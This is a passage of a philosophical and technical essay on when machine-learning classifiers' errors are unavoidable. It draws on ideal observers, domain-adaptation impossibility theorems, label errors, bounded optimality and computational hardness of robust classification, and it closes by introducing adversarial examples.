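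An example of missing information is the Ames room, which Adelbert Ames first described in the 1950s. Someone who looks into it through a peephole sees an ordinary rectangular room. Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, explains that the far wall slants, so one of its corners is much farther from the viewer than the other. The wall also gets taller towards the farther corner, so both corners take up the same angle at the peephole. The light reaching the peephole has the same pattern as light from a rectangular room. Rogers calls such a construction a "facsimile" and argues that no seeing machine, biological or artificial, could tell it from the original.

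Rogers concludes that the Ames room isn't an illusion and that its true shape is irrelevant. He criticises the vision scientist Dejan Todorović, who holds that seeing a rectangular room is correct for the normal room and wrong for the Ames room. Much of this dispute disappears if an error can also be a limitation. The viewer is wrong about the room's shape, but an ideal observer at the peephole would be wrong too. The true shape still matters to anyone who has to walk to the far corner, so Rogers goes too far in calling it irrelevant.

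The light fits many shapes of room, so an ideal observer would still need a reason to answer "rectangular". One reason is that rooms of other shapes hardly ever produce this pattern by accident. *Runeson, Nomic Constraints, and Coincidences* (2010), a blog post, quotes the psychologist Runeson's estimate that the chance is about 1 in 100 million even for a simple, bare room. If only one room in a thousand were rectangular and all the others had random shapes, the odds would still be about 100,000 to 1 that a room that looked exactly rectangular was rectangular.

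Those odds don't apply to rooms that someone built to deceive. In an exhibition where nine out of ten peepholes looked into Ames rooms, the best answer would be "not rectangular". A visitor who kept answering "rectangular" would have the same problem as the classifier on the cattle farm, and would be wrong 90% of the time.

The peephole removes the information that two eyes or a moving head would provide. Rogers expected that viewers who used both eyes would see the room's true shape, but in his experiments the differences between the two eyes' images were not enough to override the perspective. Missing information therefore doesn't fully explain the error. The available information could still make the error unavoidable if those differences are weak evidence compared with how rare such rooms are. Otherwise, the visual system is giving too little weight to information it has. To find out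 which is true, researchers would have to calculate what an ideal observer would conclude from both kinds of evidence.

### Accuracy given up for something else

Ganson's main argument concerns errors that are neither malfunctions nor limitations. Animals often give up accuracy for some other benefit. Insects adapted for high-speed pursuit by day sacrifice accuracy for speed, while nocturnal bees see more accurately in dim light but respond more slowly. Senses also use a lot of energy, so an animal may save some by seeing less accurately.

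When a healthy insect makes an error because it sees quickly, Ganson says it has not malfunctioned, because its senses are working normally for its species. He says the error need not come from an imperfect cue. It is not a limitation either, because an ideal observer that aimed only at accuracy would have avoided it. It is still a loss of accuracy, and biologists need to count it as one to explain why species have different senses. Ganson concludes that theories that equate sensory error with malfunction cannot account for such errors.

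Suppose an insect has to tell prey from a predator, which are equally common, and each glimpse gives the right answer 80% of the time. If it takes three independent glimpses and goes with the majority, it is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. Now suppose an error carries a penalty of 1 and each glimpse a penalty of 0.1. The expected penalty is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30 with one glimpse and 0.3 + 0.104 = 0.404 with three, so the insect does better to act after one. If three glimpses are the most it could ever take, 10.4 points of its 20% error rate are a limitation, and the other 9.6 are accuracy it gives up for speed.

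One could object that an ideal observer with the insect's goal, which includes speed, would also stop after one glimpse, so all 20 points are a limitation. Ganson replies that this would hide the accuracy lost to the trade-off. He proposes comparing two ideal observers, one that aims only at accuracy and one that balances accuracy against the animal's other needs. The difference between their error rates measures that loss.

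This is a good way to measure the lost accuracy, but it doesn't fit well with his definition of deficient performance, which compares the real observer with an ideal observer that has the same goal. By that definition, the insect's performance isn't deficient. It seems better to say that the insect sees less accurately than it could have, but hasn't used its senses badly. An engineer who sends small pictures from a camera to save its battery makes the same kind of trade-off, and whether the extra errors are a defect depends on how much accuracy the specification requires.

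### Who specifies the observer

Ganson wants standards of accuracy to exist in nature rather than be imposed by people. But someone has to choose the ideal observer's goal, information and constraints, and these choices can change the verdict. The table shows this for silhouettes on the cattle farm.

| Goal | Information | Ideal observer's answer | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | Silhouette and the training region's mix | "Horse" | 80% |
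| Fewest errors | Silhouette and the farm's mix | "Cow" | 20% |
| Fewest errors | Silhouette, the farm's mix and a heat image that distinguishes the animals | The correct animal | 0% |
| Lowest cost, if calling a horse a cow costs ten times as much as calling a cow a horse | Silhouette and the farm's mix | "Horse" | 80% |

In the last row, answering "horse" has an expected loss of 0.80 × 1 = 0.8 per silhouette, and answering "cow" has an expected loss of 0.20 × 10 = 2. The ideal observer therefore gives the same answers as the classifier. The match is coincidental, because the classifier answers "horse" because of the mix in another region and would do so whatever the losses were. Ganson requires that the match not be coincidental in order to exclude cases like this.

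Constraints are the easiest of the three to abuse. Ganson counts the eye's receptors as a constraint, so failing to distinguish some mixtures of light is a limitation. But if every fact about a system counted as a constraint, the ideal observer could only do what the system already does, and every error would be a limitation. A developer could then excuse any mistake by counting the classifier's weights as constraints.

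One way to prevent this is to count something as a constraint only if it would stay the same when the part being examined is replaced. To judge the rule the classifier learned, we hold its training data and the camera's pictures fixed. No other rule would have been a better choice given those, so the errors on the farm are a limitation of the rule. To judge the decision to install the classifier on the farm, we hold the classifier fixed and ask what the operator could have known. The operator could have counted the herd, so that decision was deficient. The two verdicts don't conflict, because one is about the rule and the other is about the decision to install the classifier.

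### Why no learner can handle every shift

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that someone who knows the distribution can achieve. A learner has to work out a rule from examples, and under distribution shift its labelled examples come from a different distribution than the one it is tested on. It may therefore do badly even where the Bayes error is zero.

The simplest proof uses the cats and dogs that swap labels in *Environment and Distribution Shift*. Suppose that in world A the labels stay as they were in training, and that in world B they are all swapped. The learner receives the same labelled training pictures and the same new, unlabelled pictures in both worlds, so it produces the same rule *h*. Every new picture that *h* gets right in one world, it gets wrong in the other. Therefore

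error of *h* in A + error of *h* in B = 1,

and the learner must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. More pictures don't help, and neither does a better algorithm. The learner needs some assumption about how the old and new distributions are related.

### Which assumptions are enough

In domain adaptation, a learner uses labelled examples from one place, the source, to make predictions about another, the target, where it has only unlabelled examples. For example, a spam filter trained on someone's work email may have to sort their personal email. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions that people often make about the source and target.

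| Assumption | Definition | Does it hold for dusk silhouettes? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(*y* given *x*) is the same in both places | No. The probability of "horse" is 0.95 in one and 0.20 in the other |
| Similar inputs | For any two rules the learner might choose, the inputs on which they disagree are about equally common in both places | Yes. Every input is the same silhouette |
| A good joint rule | Some available rule has a low error in both places | No. The best rule's two error rates add up to 0.85 |

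The 0.85 is the sum of the error rates for always answering "horse", which is wrong 5% of the time in the training region and 80% of the time on the farm. Always answering "cow" is wrong 95% of the time in the training region and 20% of the time on the farm, for a sum of 1.15.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that a learning algorithm with no labelled examples from the target can fail under covariate shift even when either the source and target inputs are similar or a single rule is accurate on both. For every such algorithm, each case includes situations in which the algorithm has at least an even chance of being wrong at least half the time.

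A rule that fits the source can fail on the target even when covariate shift holds and the two sets of inputs are similar. In one example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each rule answers 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. The source has six evenly spaced inputs, all labelled 0, and the target has six others in between them, all labelled 1. The inputs are similar because any interval contains nearly the same share of the source inputs as of the target inputs, and spacing the inputs more closely makes the difference as small as one likes. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both the source and the target, so none has conflicting labels. But any rule that makes no mistakes on the source gets at least five of the six target inputs wrong.

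The example also shows that assuming covariate shift may rule out very little. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, as with photographs, the same input will hardly ever appear in both samples. Ben-David and colleagues point out that almost any pattern of labels is then consistent with the assumption.

A good joint rule doesn't help if the learner can't identify it from the data. Suppose all the source inputs are below 0.3 and labelled 1, and the target inputs are between 0.5 and 0.6. If the true cutoff is 0.4, every target label is 0, and if it is 0.7, every target label is 1. In both cases, a rule with the true cutoff is perfect on source and target, but the learner has the same data whichever cutoff is true. The developers of the roadside detector that learned a texture had much the same problem.

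#### Reweighting can help or harm

A common remedy is to give more weight to the source examples that look most like the target. Ben-David and colleagues warn that this can greatly improve the result in one task and ruin it in another, even though the learner sees the same data in both.

In *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) retell one of their examples. In a version with convenient numbers, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 everywhere else. All the target inputs are above 0.9. The rules again predict 1 below a cutoff and 0 above it. Ordinary training gives a cutoff of 0.7, because that gets 10% of the source wrong while a cutoff of 1 gets 20% wrong. If the target's labels follow the source's pattern, they are all 1, and the cutoff of 0.7 gets every one wrong. Reweighting uses only the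 source examples above 0.9, so it gives a cutoff of 1, which gets every target label right.

Now suppose the target's labels are all 0. The learner has the same data as before, because it never had those labels. Ordinary training gets everything right and reweighting gets everything wrong. Reweighting is safe here only if the source's labels also apply to the target, and the learner can't confirm that from its data.

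#### What restores a guarantee

Redko and colleagues explain that when the source and target have similar inputs and a single rule predicts well on both, even the simplest method works, which is to train on the source and apply the learned rule to the target. The covariate shift assumption is then unnecessary.

It is hard to know whether the assumptions hold. Unlabelled examples from the two places are enough to estimate how similar the inputs are, but Redko and colleagues note that estimating the joint rule's error usually requires at least some labelled examples from the target. Checking that the new pictures look like the old ones therefore does not establish that the joint rule's error is low, which the guarantee also requires.

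Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a related bound on how badly a rule learned from the source can do. If training data are plentiful, its error on the target is at most the sum of

- the lowest error that any available rule has on the source,
- the average difference between the two places' labelling, and
- the difference between their inputs.

For the dusk silhouettes, if "labelling" means the probability of "horse", the bound is 0.05 + (0.95 − 0.20) + 0 = 0.80, which equals the classifier's error on the farm. Many bounds of this kind are much looser. The calculation also requires knowing the farm's share of horses, so it explains the failure better than it could have predicted it.

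#### What unlabelled pictures can contribute

Sometimes unlabelled target examples are enough to choose the right rule. In an example from Redko and colleagues, simplified here to one dimension, the possible inputs are −1, 0 and 1, with labels 1, 0 and 1. No rule with a single cutoff gets all three right. If the target contains only −1 and 0, or only 0 and 1, such a rule can be perfect, but each case needs a different one. A few unlabelled target examples show which rule is needed, and no number of labelled source examples could replace them.

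The camera on the cattle farm can do something similar if it also takes pictures by day. Estimating the label mix from the classifier's outputs fails on silhouettes alone, but suppose again that half the pictures come from daylight, when the classifier makes no mistakes. If *p* is the share of horses, the classifier answers "horse" for all of the horses and for the half of the cows that pass at dusk, so the share of "horse" answers is

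*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*).

On the farm, 60% of the model's answers are "horse". Solving for *p*, the share of horses, gives 0.20, so the best answer at dusk is "cow". Changing the answer from "horse" to "cow" cuts the error rate at dusk from 80% to 20%. The operator can work this out without labelling any pictures or counting the animals.

This works only if the mix of animals is the same at dusk as by day. If the farmer brings the cows in every evening, the estimate will be wrong. When the mix is the same, all the farm's pictures together contain enough information to remove the extra 60 points, though a single silhouette does not. The 60 points were therefore unavoidable on the first evening, before the camera had collected any daylight pictures, but avoidable a month later.

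Another approach trains a network to describe pictures internally in a way that doesn't reveal where they came from, in the hope that the same rule will then work everywhere. Zhao et al., in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, prove that this forces errors when the label mix differs between places. A simple version of the reasoning applies to the dusk case. If the network's descriptions have the same distribution in both places, it has lost the information about place that it needed, and it will answer "horse" for the same share *q* of the pictures in each. Its error rate is then at least |*q* − 0.95| in the training region and at least |*q* − 0.20| on the farm, and these add up to at least 0.75 whatever *q* is.

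Even where adaptation is possible, it may need a great deal of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner prove that the total number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the training and target distributions are related. They also describe settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled and drawn from the target distribution. Unlabelled examples are often much cheaper to collect than labelled ones.

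*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that people often read such results too pessimistically, as if domain adaptation could never be efficient. It argues that the proof has no implications for the most important problems, those a learner could solve efficiently without the shift.

These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't by themselves excuse a model that fails after a shift. They show that some set of labels would defeat any given learner, but not that the labels in a particular town or hospital are like that. Ben-David and colleagues themselves say that domain adaptation clearly works in practice for animals, people and machines. An ideal observer can also use facts about which shifts are likely, and would give hardly any weight to the possibility that cats had become dogs overnight. A developer who calls an error unavoidable therefore has to show that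 the model's data left the right answer open, and that nothing in the data made the right answer more likely than the one the model gave.

### When the label is at fault

All of these calculations assume that the labels used to count errors are correct. But the people who assign labels make mistakes or have to choose between several reasonable ones. Researchers have studied this closely for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories long used to compare image classifiers.

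Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to find suspicious labels and had people check them. They estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. Suppose a classifier is actually wrong about 2% of pictures, and its errors are unrelated to the label errors. Its measured error rate will be about 7.8%, and in about three quarters of its apparent mistakes the classifier will be right and the label wrong. But the same pictures may confuse both people and classifiers, so the true proportion could be quite different.

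In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) checked by hand the remaining mistakes of a few leading classifiers, using a version of the test that accepts several labels per picture. Nearly half of these turned out not to be mistakes. But about 40% were obviously wrong to the human reviewers, so faulty labels don't explain all of the mistakes.

Ambiguous labels and wrong labels need different remedies. ImageNet has separate categories called "sunglass" and "sunglasses". If pictures of the same kind were divided evenly between them, even an ideal observer would be marked wrong half the time, despite recognizing the object in every picture. Accepting either label would remove this error without changing the classifier. A wrong label, such as "horse" on a photograph of a cow, has to be corrected.

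Faulty labels can also look like an effect of distribution shift. If 2% of the labels are wrong in an old test set and 6% are wrong in a new one, a classifier that makes no mistakes will seem to lose four points of accuracy on the new one.

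## Errors that no feasible algorithm would avoid

An ideal observer knows every relevant probability and works out the best answer instantly. Nobody can build such an observer for photographs of animals, so a classifier can do worse than the Bayes error even if its developers did everything they could. Under a more lenient standard, an error is normal if no feasible algorithm, meaning one that someone could have built, would have done better.

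The claim needs some repair before anyone can test it. For any single error, there is a trivial program that avoids it. The one-line program "always answer 'cow'" labels every cow on the farm correctly. So the comparison has to be between error rates over a stated range of cases. If *F* is the set of feasible algorithms and err(*a*) is the error rate of algorithm *a* on those cases, the model's error rate is normal when

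err(model) = min err(*a*), over all *a* in *F*.

The rule "always answer 'cow'" is still a problem, because any computer can run it and it errs on only 20% of the farm's silhouettes. But developers who had only pictures from the training region had no reason to choose it, so a feasible algorithm must be one that someone could have found as well as run. It also helps to compare whole procedures, from the available data to the answers, rather than finished rules.

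### The limits that "feasible" can refer to

| Limit | A better algorithm is infeasible because | What would lift the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The available examples don't single out a better rule | More examples, or different ones |
| Training computation | The examples determine a better rule, but finding it takes too long | Faster training methods or more computers |
| Running time | The better rule takes too long to produce each answer | A faster machine or a later deadline |
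| Architecture | The system's design can't express the better rule | A different design |
| Knowledge | Nobody had thought of the method when the developers built the model | Research |

The same error rate can be normal under one limit but not under another, so a claim that an error is unavoidable needs to specify which limits are fixed. For example, a classifier trained for an hour on a laptop may be as accurate as that much computation allows, but much less accurate than it could be if trained on the same examples with more computation.

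### The best program for a given machine

Computer scientists worked out a precise version of this standard for running time and architecture. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, objected to defining rationality as always taking the best action, because working out which action is best takes time. They note that a chess program that calculates the right move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, which would make it lose on time under tournament rules.

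They describe an agent by a function from everything it has perceived so far to its next action. For a machine *M*, they define Feasible(*M*) as the set of such functions that some program can carry out on *M*. A function can be computable without being feasible in this sense, because a feasible function has to deliver each action at the right moment. A program is **bounded-optimal** if no other program for the same machine has a higher expected score in the environments it will face:

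*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), over all programs *l* that run on *M*,

where *V* is the expected score and **E** is the set of environments, weighted by how likely each one is.

Their main illustration is a machine that reads addresses and sorts mail. They also give an example with three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose these rules sort mail, and quality is the share of letters that end up in the right bin. If each letter must be sorted within 6 seconds, the best program uses the 5-second rule and gets half the letters wrong. The 7-second rule would missort 20 fewer letters in every 100, but it can't finish in time. On a machine twice as fast, it finishes in 3.5 seconds, and a program that still uses the middle rule is no longer bounded-optimal.

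Uncertainty about the deadline can also make a faster rule better. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, the slowest rule finishes in time for only 30% of letters and sorts 21% of all letters correctly (0.3 × 0.7), while the middle rule sorts 25% correctly (0.5 × 0.5).

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar standard to people under the name "resource rationality". They ask which mental strategy makes the best use of a person's limited time and capacity to think, and compare that strategy with what people do.

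Bounded optimality is in one respect too strict a test of whether a developer is at fault, because the best program exists by definition but may be unknown. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is about 67 million bits, so there are about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs. At least one of them must be the best at tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian concede that they can't yet identify it.

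The standard is also too lenient, because it treats the machine as fixed. A program can be the best possible for a machine that was far too small for the job, even if the person who chose that machine could have chosen a better one.

### How close people come to their own best

Rahnev and Denison (2018) reviewed the evidence in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* and found that people depart from the optimum in virtually every class of perceptual task. An error that people share with a model is therefore weaker evidence that the error is hard to avoid than it would be if human perception made the best possible use of the brain's resources.

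One of their findings bears directly on the dusk example. When one of two stimuli becomes more common than the other, most studies find that people adjust their answers in the right direction but not far enough. This happens both when people have to learn the new mix from experience and when experimenters tell them the probabilities before each trial, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

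A calculation shows why people might stop adjusting too soon. Suppose the pictures at dusk show a faint trace of horns, blurred by normally distributed noise, and an observer who expects equal numbers of horses and cows classifies 69% of them correctly. On the farm, where 80% of the animals are cows, the observer should require stronger evidence before answering "horse".

| Adjustment for the farm's mix (in log odds) | Error rate on the farm |
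|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
| Half of the ideal adjustment | 20.8% |
| All of it | 18.6% |

Making half of the adjustment brings more than four fifths of the benefit, so someone who adjusts by trial and error would notice little improvement from going further. Rahnev and Denison report this explanation as the "flat-maxima" hypothesis, though they also discuss others, such as distorted ideas of probability.

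Some errors that look like limits on human ability are avoidable. Even trained doctors and airport screeners miss too many rare targets, such as tumours in mammograms or weapons in luggage. But two studies found that people took longer and missed fewer targets if they had first practised on a set with many targets and received feedback. Their eyes and brains could therefore support a better procedure than the one they had been using.

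Rahnev and Denison think the question of whether people are optimal is badly posed, because the answer depends on which assumptions one grants. An ideal observer's best decision depends on the evidence, the prior and the loss function, and if a researcher can adjust these to fit, almost any behaviour comes out optimal. They cite a theorem that for any decision rule, evidence and loss function, there is a prior that makes the rule optimal. In their extreme case, an observer who shuts her eyes and guesses has a perfect decision rule, given that she has no evidence.

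Rahnev and Denison would rather have researchers propose a specific account of each component and test it with new tasks. The slow-motion prior of Weiss and colleagues is one component that needs such testing, and Rahnev and Denison report that later experiments have challenged it.

This approach works well for the dusk classifier, where only the prior is out of date. The operator can work out what to change from that diagnosis, but not from the label "suboptimal". But the operator still has to decide whether to accept the model's error rate, and that is hard to do without comparing the model with the best available alternative.

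### When a good rule exists but nobody can find it

Theoretical computer scientists have proved that finding a good rule can be infeasible even when one exists and the examples determine it. Some of these proofs concern robust classification, in which a classifier must stay correct when someone slightly changes the input. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why known classifiers are not robust, and a follow-up paper added a fifth. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, call these five possibilities "worlds".

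| World | Does a robust classifier exist? | What prevents developers from having one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No classifier could be robust |
| 2 | Yes, but every one runs too slowly | Running time |
| 3 | Yes, and it runs quickly | Learning it takes too many examples |
| 4 | Yes, and a moderate number of examples determines it | Training takes too long |
| 5 | Yes, and an efficient training method exists | Perhaps nobody has found the method yet |

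Bubeck and colleagues argue that a lack of data is probably not the obstacle to learning a robust classifier. If one exists among a finite list of candidates, the number of examples needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Bad candidates soon make mistakes on the examples, so a moderate sample is enough to rule them all out. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the logarithm is only about 69. But finding the classifier this way requires checking every candidate, and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, so the computation can be infeasible even when there are enough examples.

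Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that a simple linear rule handles well as long as nobody alters the inputs. A moderate number of examples is enough to determine a robust rule, but any **statistical query** method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions to find one. Statistical query methods learn only from averages over the data, not from individual examples. They include most known learning algorithms, among them stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The theorem doesn't cover other methods, such as labelling a new input by its nearest neighbours, although Bubeck and colleagues expect the task to be hard for those as well.

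#### A task built from a secret key

The follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), covers every method that runs in a reasonable time, but it relies on an unproven assumption from cryptography. Its construction uses a pseudo-random generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a long one that looks random. Anyone with this generator's secret key can quickly tell its output from truly random strings, but if the assumption is right, nobody can do so in a reasonable time without the key.

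Each input in one class is a 0 followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator with a secret key, and each input in the other is a 1 followed by truly random bits. An ordinary classifier can read the label off the first bit. If an attacker always sets that bit to 0, the classifier has to distinguish the generator's output from random bits. A classifier that contains the key can do this quickly. The training examples determine the key in principle, but a feasible training method that could extract it would break the cryptography.

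Degwekar and colleagues pointed out that the fast classifier with the key in this construction tolerates only a fixed number of altered bits, however long the string is. They fixed this with error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that a reader can recover a damaged message. In their version, an efficient classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits, yet no efficient method can learn a classifier that does better than chance against the attacker. They also need only a weaker assumption, that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

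They also constructed tasks in World 2, for which a robust classifier exists but every such classifier is too slow to run, so no amount of training would help.

#### Whether real tasks are like this

These theorems show that the excuse "no feasible algorithm would have done better" can be true, but not that it is true for photographs of animals. Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it is. They prove a converse, that any task with an efficient robust classifier that nobody can efficiently learn would yield a one-way function. Under some further conditions, it would also yield a weak form of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. They would be very surprised if a collection of ordinary pictures could be used to build cryptography. They guess, optimistically, that where a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient way to learn it also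 exists, and researchers haven't found it yet.

The argument has an acknowledged gap. It defines a task as hard only if a single efficient attacker defeats every efficiently learned classifier. A natural task could be hard in a weaker sense, with a different attack for each classifier, and then the converse wouldn't apply. "Efficient" is also a coarse term, since it means only that running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A method that would take a thousand years on today's computers could still be efficient in this sense.

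### Learning that certifies its result or rejects the data

Distribution shift makes learning harder in a different way. As the impossibility theorems of Ben-David and colleagues show, no learner can always succeed without labels for the new examples. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, ask for something weaker. Their learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled new ones, and it either rejects the new data or accepts them and returns a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

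- If it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the new data is at most a chosen value ε.
- If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

Without the second condition, a learner could satisfy the definition by rejecting everything.

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 below some unknown cutoff and 0 above it. If the training examples show that the cutoff lies between 0.48 and 0.52, the learner can correctly label every input outside that interval. It accepts the new inputs if the share that falls inside the interval is at most ε. In the earlier example, all the training inputs were below 0.3 and had the label 1, so the cutoff could be anywhere above them. The new inputs lay between 0.5 and 0.6, so the learner would have rejected them.

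For more complicated rules, the learner from Klivans and colleagues compares averages in the two sets of inputs, such as the average of each number, its square and its product with each other number. If any differ noticeably, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies with it. The method works for any rule that lies between two polynomials that stay close together on the training inputs. If the averages match, the two polynomials also stay close together on the new inputs, so the rule between them can't behave very differently there.

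Certification sometimes takes far more time than ordinary learning. Consider monotone rules on *d* yes-or-no inputs, in which changing a "no" to a "yes" can never lower the answer. Known methods learn these in time that grows roughly like 2 to the power of √*d*, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any certifying learner needs time that grows like 2 to the power of *d*. With 100 inputs and constants left out, learning takes about a thousand steps and certifying takes about 10³⁰. A developer might then be able to build a good classifier for familiar data but have no feasible way to check it on new data.

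#### Results from 2025 and 2026

The first methods covered only simple classifiers. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extended them to networks that predict a number and included an efficient method for those with one hidden layer. It assumes nothing about the new inputs, but the training inputs must satisfy certain conditions.

Some such conditions are necessary. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that when a learner must work for any distribution of training inputs, rejecting a whole data set is computationally as hard as deciding separately about each input. Certification is therefore probably intractable even for halfspaces, rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. An efficient method for halfspaces would also solve a problem that researchers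 have been unable to solve for decades.

But the same paper describes an efficient method for halfspaces that works if the learner, before seeing the new data, can request labels for inputs it chooses. So whether the better algorithm is feasible may depend on whether a company employs someone to label inputs on request or has only a fixed set of labelled pictures.

Judgments of feasibility can also change when someone publishes a better method, because they may hold only for the methods known at the time. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that decline to answer on individual inputs unlike those in training. When the training inputs are uniformly distributed and the rule to be learned compares a quadratic expression in *d* yes-or-no variables with a threshold, the best earlier method took time exponential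 in *d*. The paper's method takes time that grows only as a fixed power of *d*.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) discusses a lower bound on the time needed to learn halfspaces from imperfect labels without any shift. This bound doesn't directly imply that certification under shift is at least as slow, because the usual definitions use different error benchmarks for the two settings.

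#### Why a certificate would not have saved the dusk classifier

If a farm sends in only silhouettes, the learner receives exactly the inputs it had in training, so the second condition requires it to accept them. Its guarantee then depends on the lowest combined error that any single rule has in training and at the farm. Klivans and colleagues prove that no certifying learner can avoid this dependence. For dusk silhouettes the combined error is 0.85, so the guarantee is useless.

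This kind of certification protects against unfamiliar inputs if one rule works in both places, but not when familiar inputs need different answers. If the farm also sent daylight pictures, the learner would have reason to reject, because cows would make up 80% of them instead of 5%.

### The dusk classifier with a memory

Those daylight pictures also make it feasible to estimate the farm's mix and correct the dusk answers, which removes the 60 avoidable points. The arithmetic takes very little computing time, so data and architecture are what limit the feasible algorithms here.

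The system needs little data because it only has to find out whether cows or horses are more common. If the animals in the daylight pictures are independent of one another and the classifier labels them correctly, the chance that at least half of the first ten are horses is about 3%, and for the first twenty it is about 0.3%. The correction could therefore start working within days, as long as the same mix of animals passes at dusk.

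Architecture is the stricter limit. The original classifier takes one picture, returns one label and keeps no record, so no program of that design can learn the farm's mix from its pictures. For that design, all of the 80% is unavoidable. If the designer can add a running count of daylight labels, 60 of those 80 percentage points become avoidable.

Whether the designer should have added the count depends partly on how likely the camera was to be moved. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the operator would move it to a farm like this one. The expected error rate at dusk would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5% without the count, and 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5% with it, once the count has enough daylight pictures. A few lines of code would nearly halve the expected errors. If the machine has room for those lines, the original program falls short of bounded optimality, even though its rule was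 the best one for silhouettes in the training region.

### Methods for places nobody has seen

On the camera's first evening at the farm, no daylight pictures exist. Researchers call this harder problem domain generalization. Developers train a model on data from several places and want it to work in a new place from which they have no data. Researchers have proposed many special training methods for this problem.

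*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that compares domain generalization methods under equal conditions, with seven datasets and nine algorithms. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled data from all the training domains, did as well as the best methods when it was implemented carefully.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that a training method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose among the models it produces. Training has many adjustable settings, and a developer who chooses them by checking results on data from the new environment is using information that a real developer wouldn't have. Comparing a model with one tuned this way means comparing it with the output of an algorithm that isn't feasible.

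DomainBed gives a developer working in 2020 a fairly good defence against the complaint that a special method would have worked better, but a weaker defence of the errors themselves. It compared only methods that existed then, and the failure of nine algorithms is weak evidence about those not yet invented. It also held the data fixed, so it didn't test whether adding pictures from one more farm would have helped more than any new algorithm.

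### What infeasibility excuses

Bubeck and colleagues cite human performance as evidence that robust image classifiers exist, since people seem to be robust classifiers with a low error rate. Human performance is good evidence that the pictures contain enough information and that something the size of a brain can use it, but much weaker evidence that a better classifier could have been learned from the developer's data. A person who recognises a cow in an odd pose has spent years watching things move, walking around them and touching them. A classifier trained only on labelled photographs may lack the examples it would need to learn the same rule.

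The fact that people also make an error is even weaker evidence that no feasible algorithm would avoid it. The screeners who missed rare targets could have done better after some practice, and a computer doesn't have people's reluctance to adjust to a new mix of cases. A person and a model may make the same error for different reasons, both avoidable.

Developers can also abuse this claim, because they choose many of the limits it depends on. They decide how many pictures to collect, how long to train, whether the system keeps a record and whether it receives the name of the site. A company could buy the cheapest processor, delete the location from every picture and then say truthfully that no feasible algorithm would have done better. As with the ideal observer, we can treat these limits as constraints when we judge the training method, but to judge the company we have to ask why it chose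 them. Courts in product cases similarly ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available.

Cost is sometimes a legitimate reason to choose a less powerful processor. A wildlife survey that can tolerate many errors may have good reason to use a cheap one, just as an insect may do better to act after one glimpse. The company then has to defend that trade-off, and it can't do so by saying that the processor couldn't run anything better.

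Even when every limit was outside the developers' control, the lack of a better feasible algorithm shows only that the developers aren't to blame. Suppose nobody could have foreseen the move to the farm, and no method known at the time would have worked on the first evening. The classifier still calls every cow at dusk a horse, so it is wrong about four animals in five. A farmer who needs to count the cattle at dusk can't use it, but can go out with a torch and count them. Comparing only algorithms leaves out that option, although it was feasible too.

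## Whether adversarial examples reveal a flaw in the model

The dusk classifier mislabels cows because its pictures don't contain enough information to tell them from horses, but classifiers also make errors when the picture does contain enough information. In 2014, researchers at Google took a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labelled correctly and changed its colour values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The classifier then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Engineers call an input like this, altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, an **adversarial example**.

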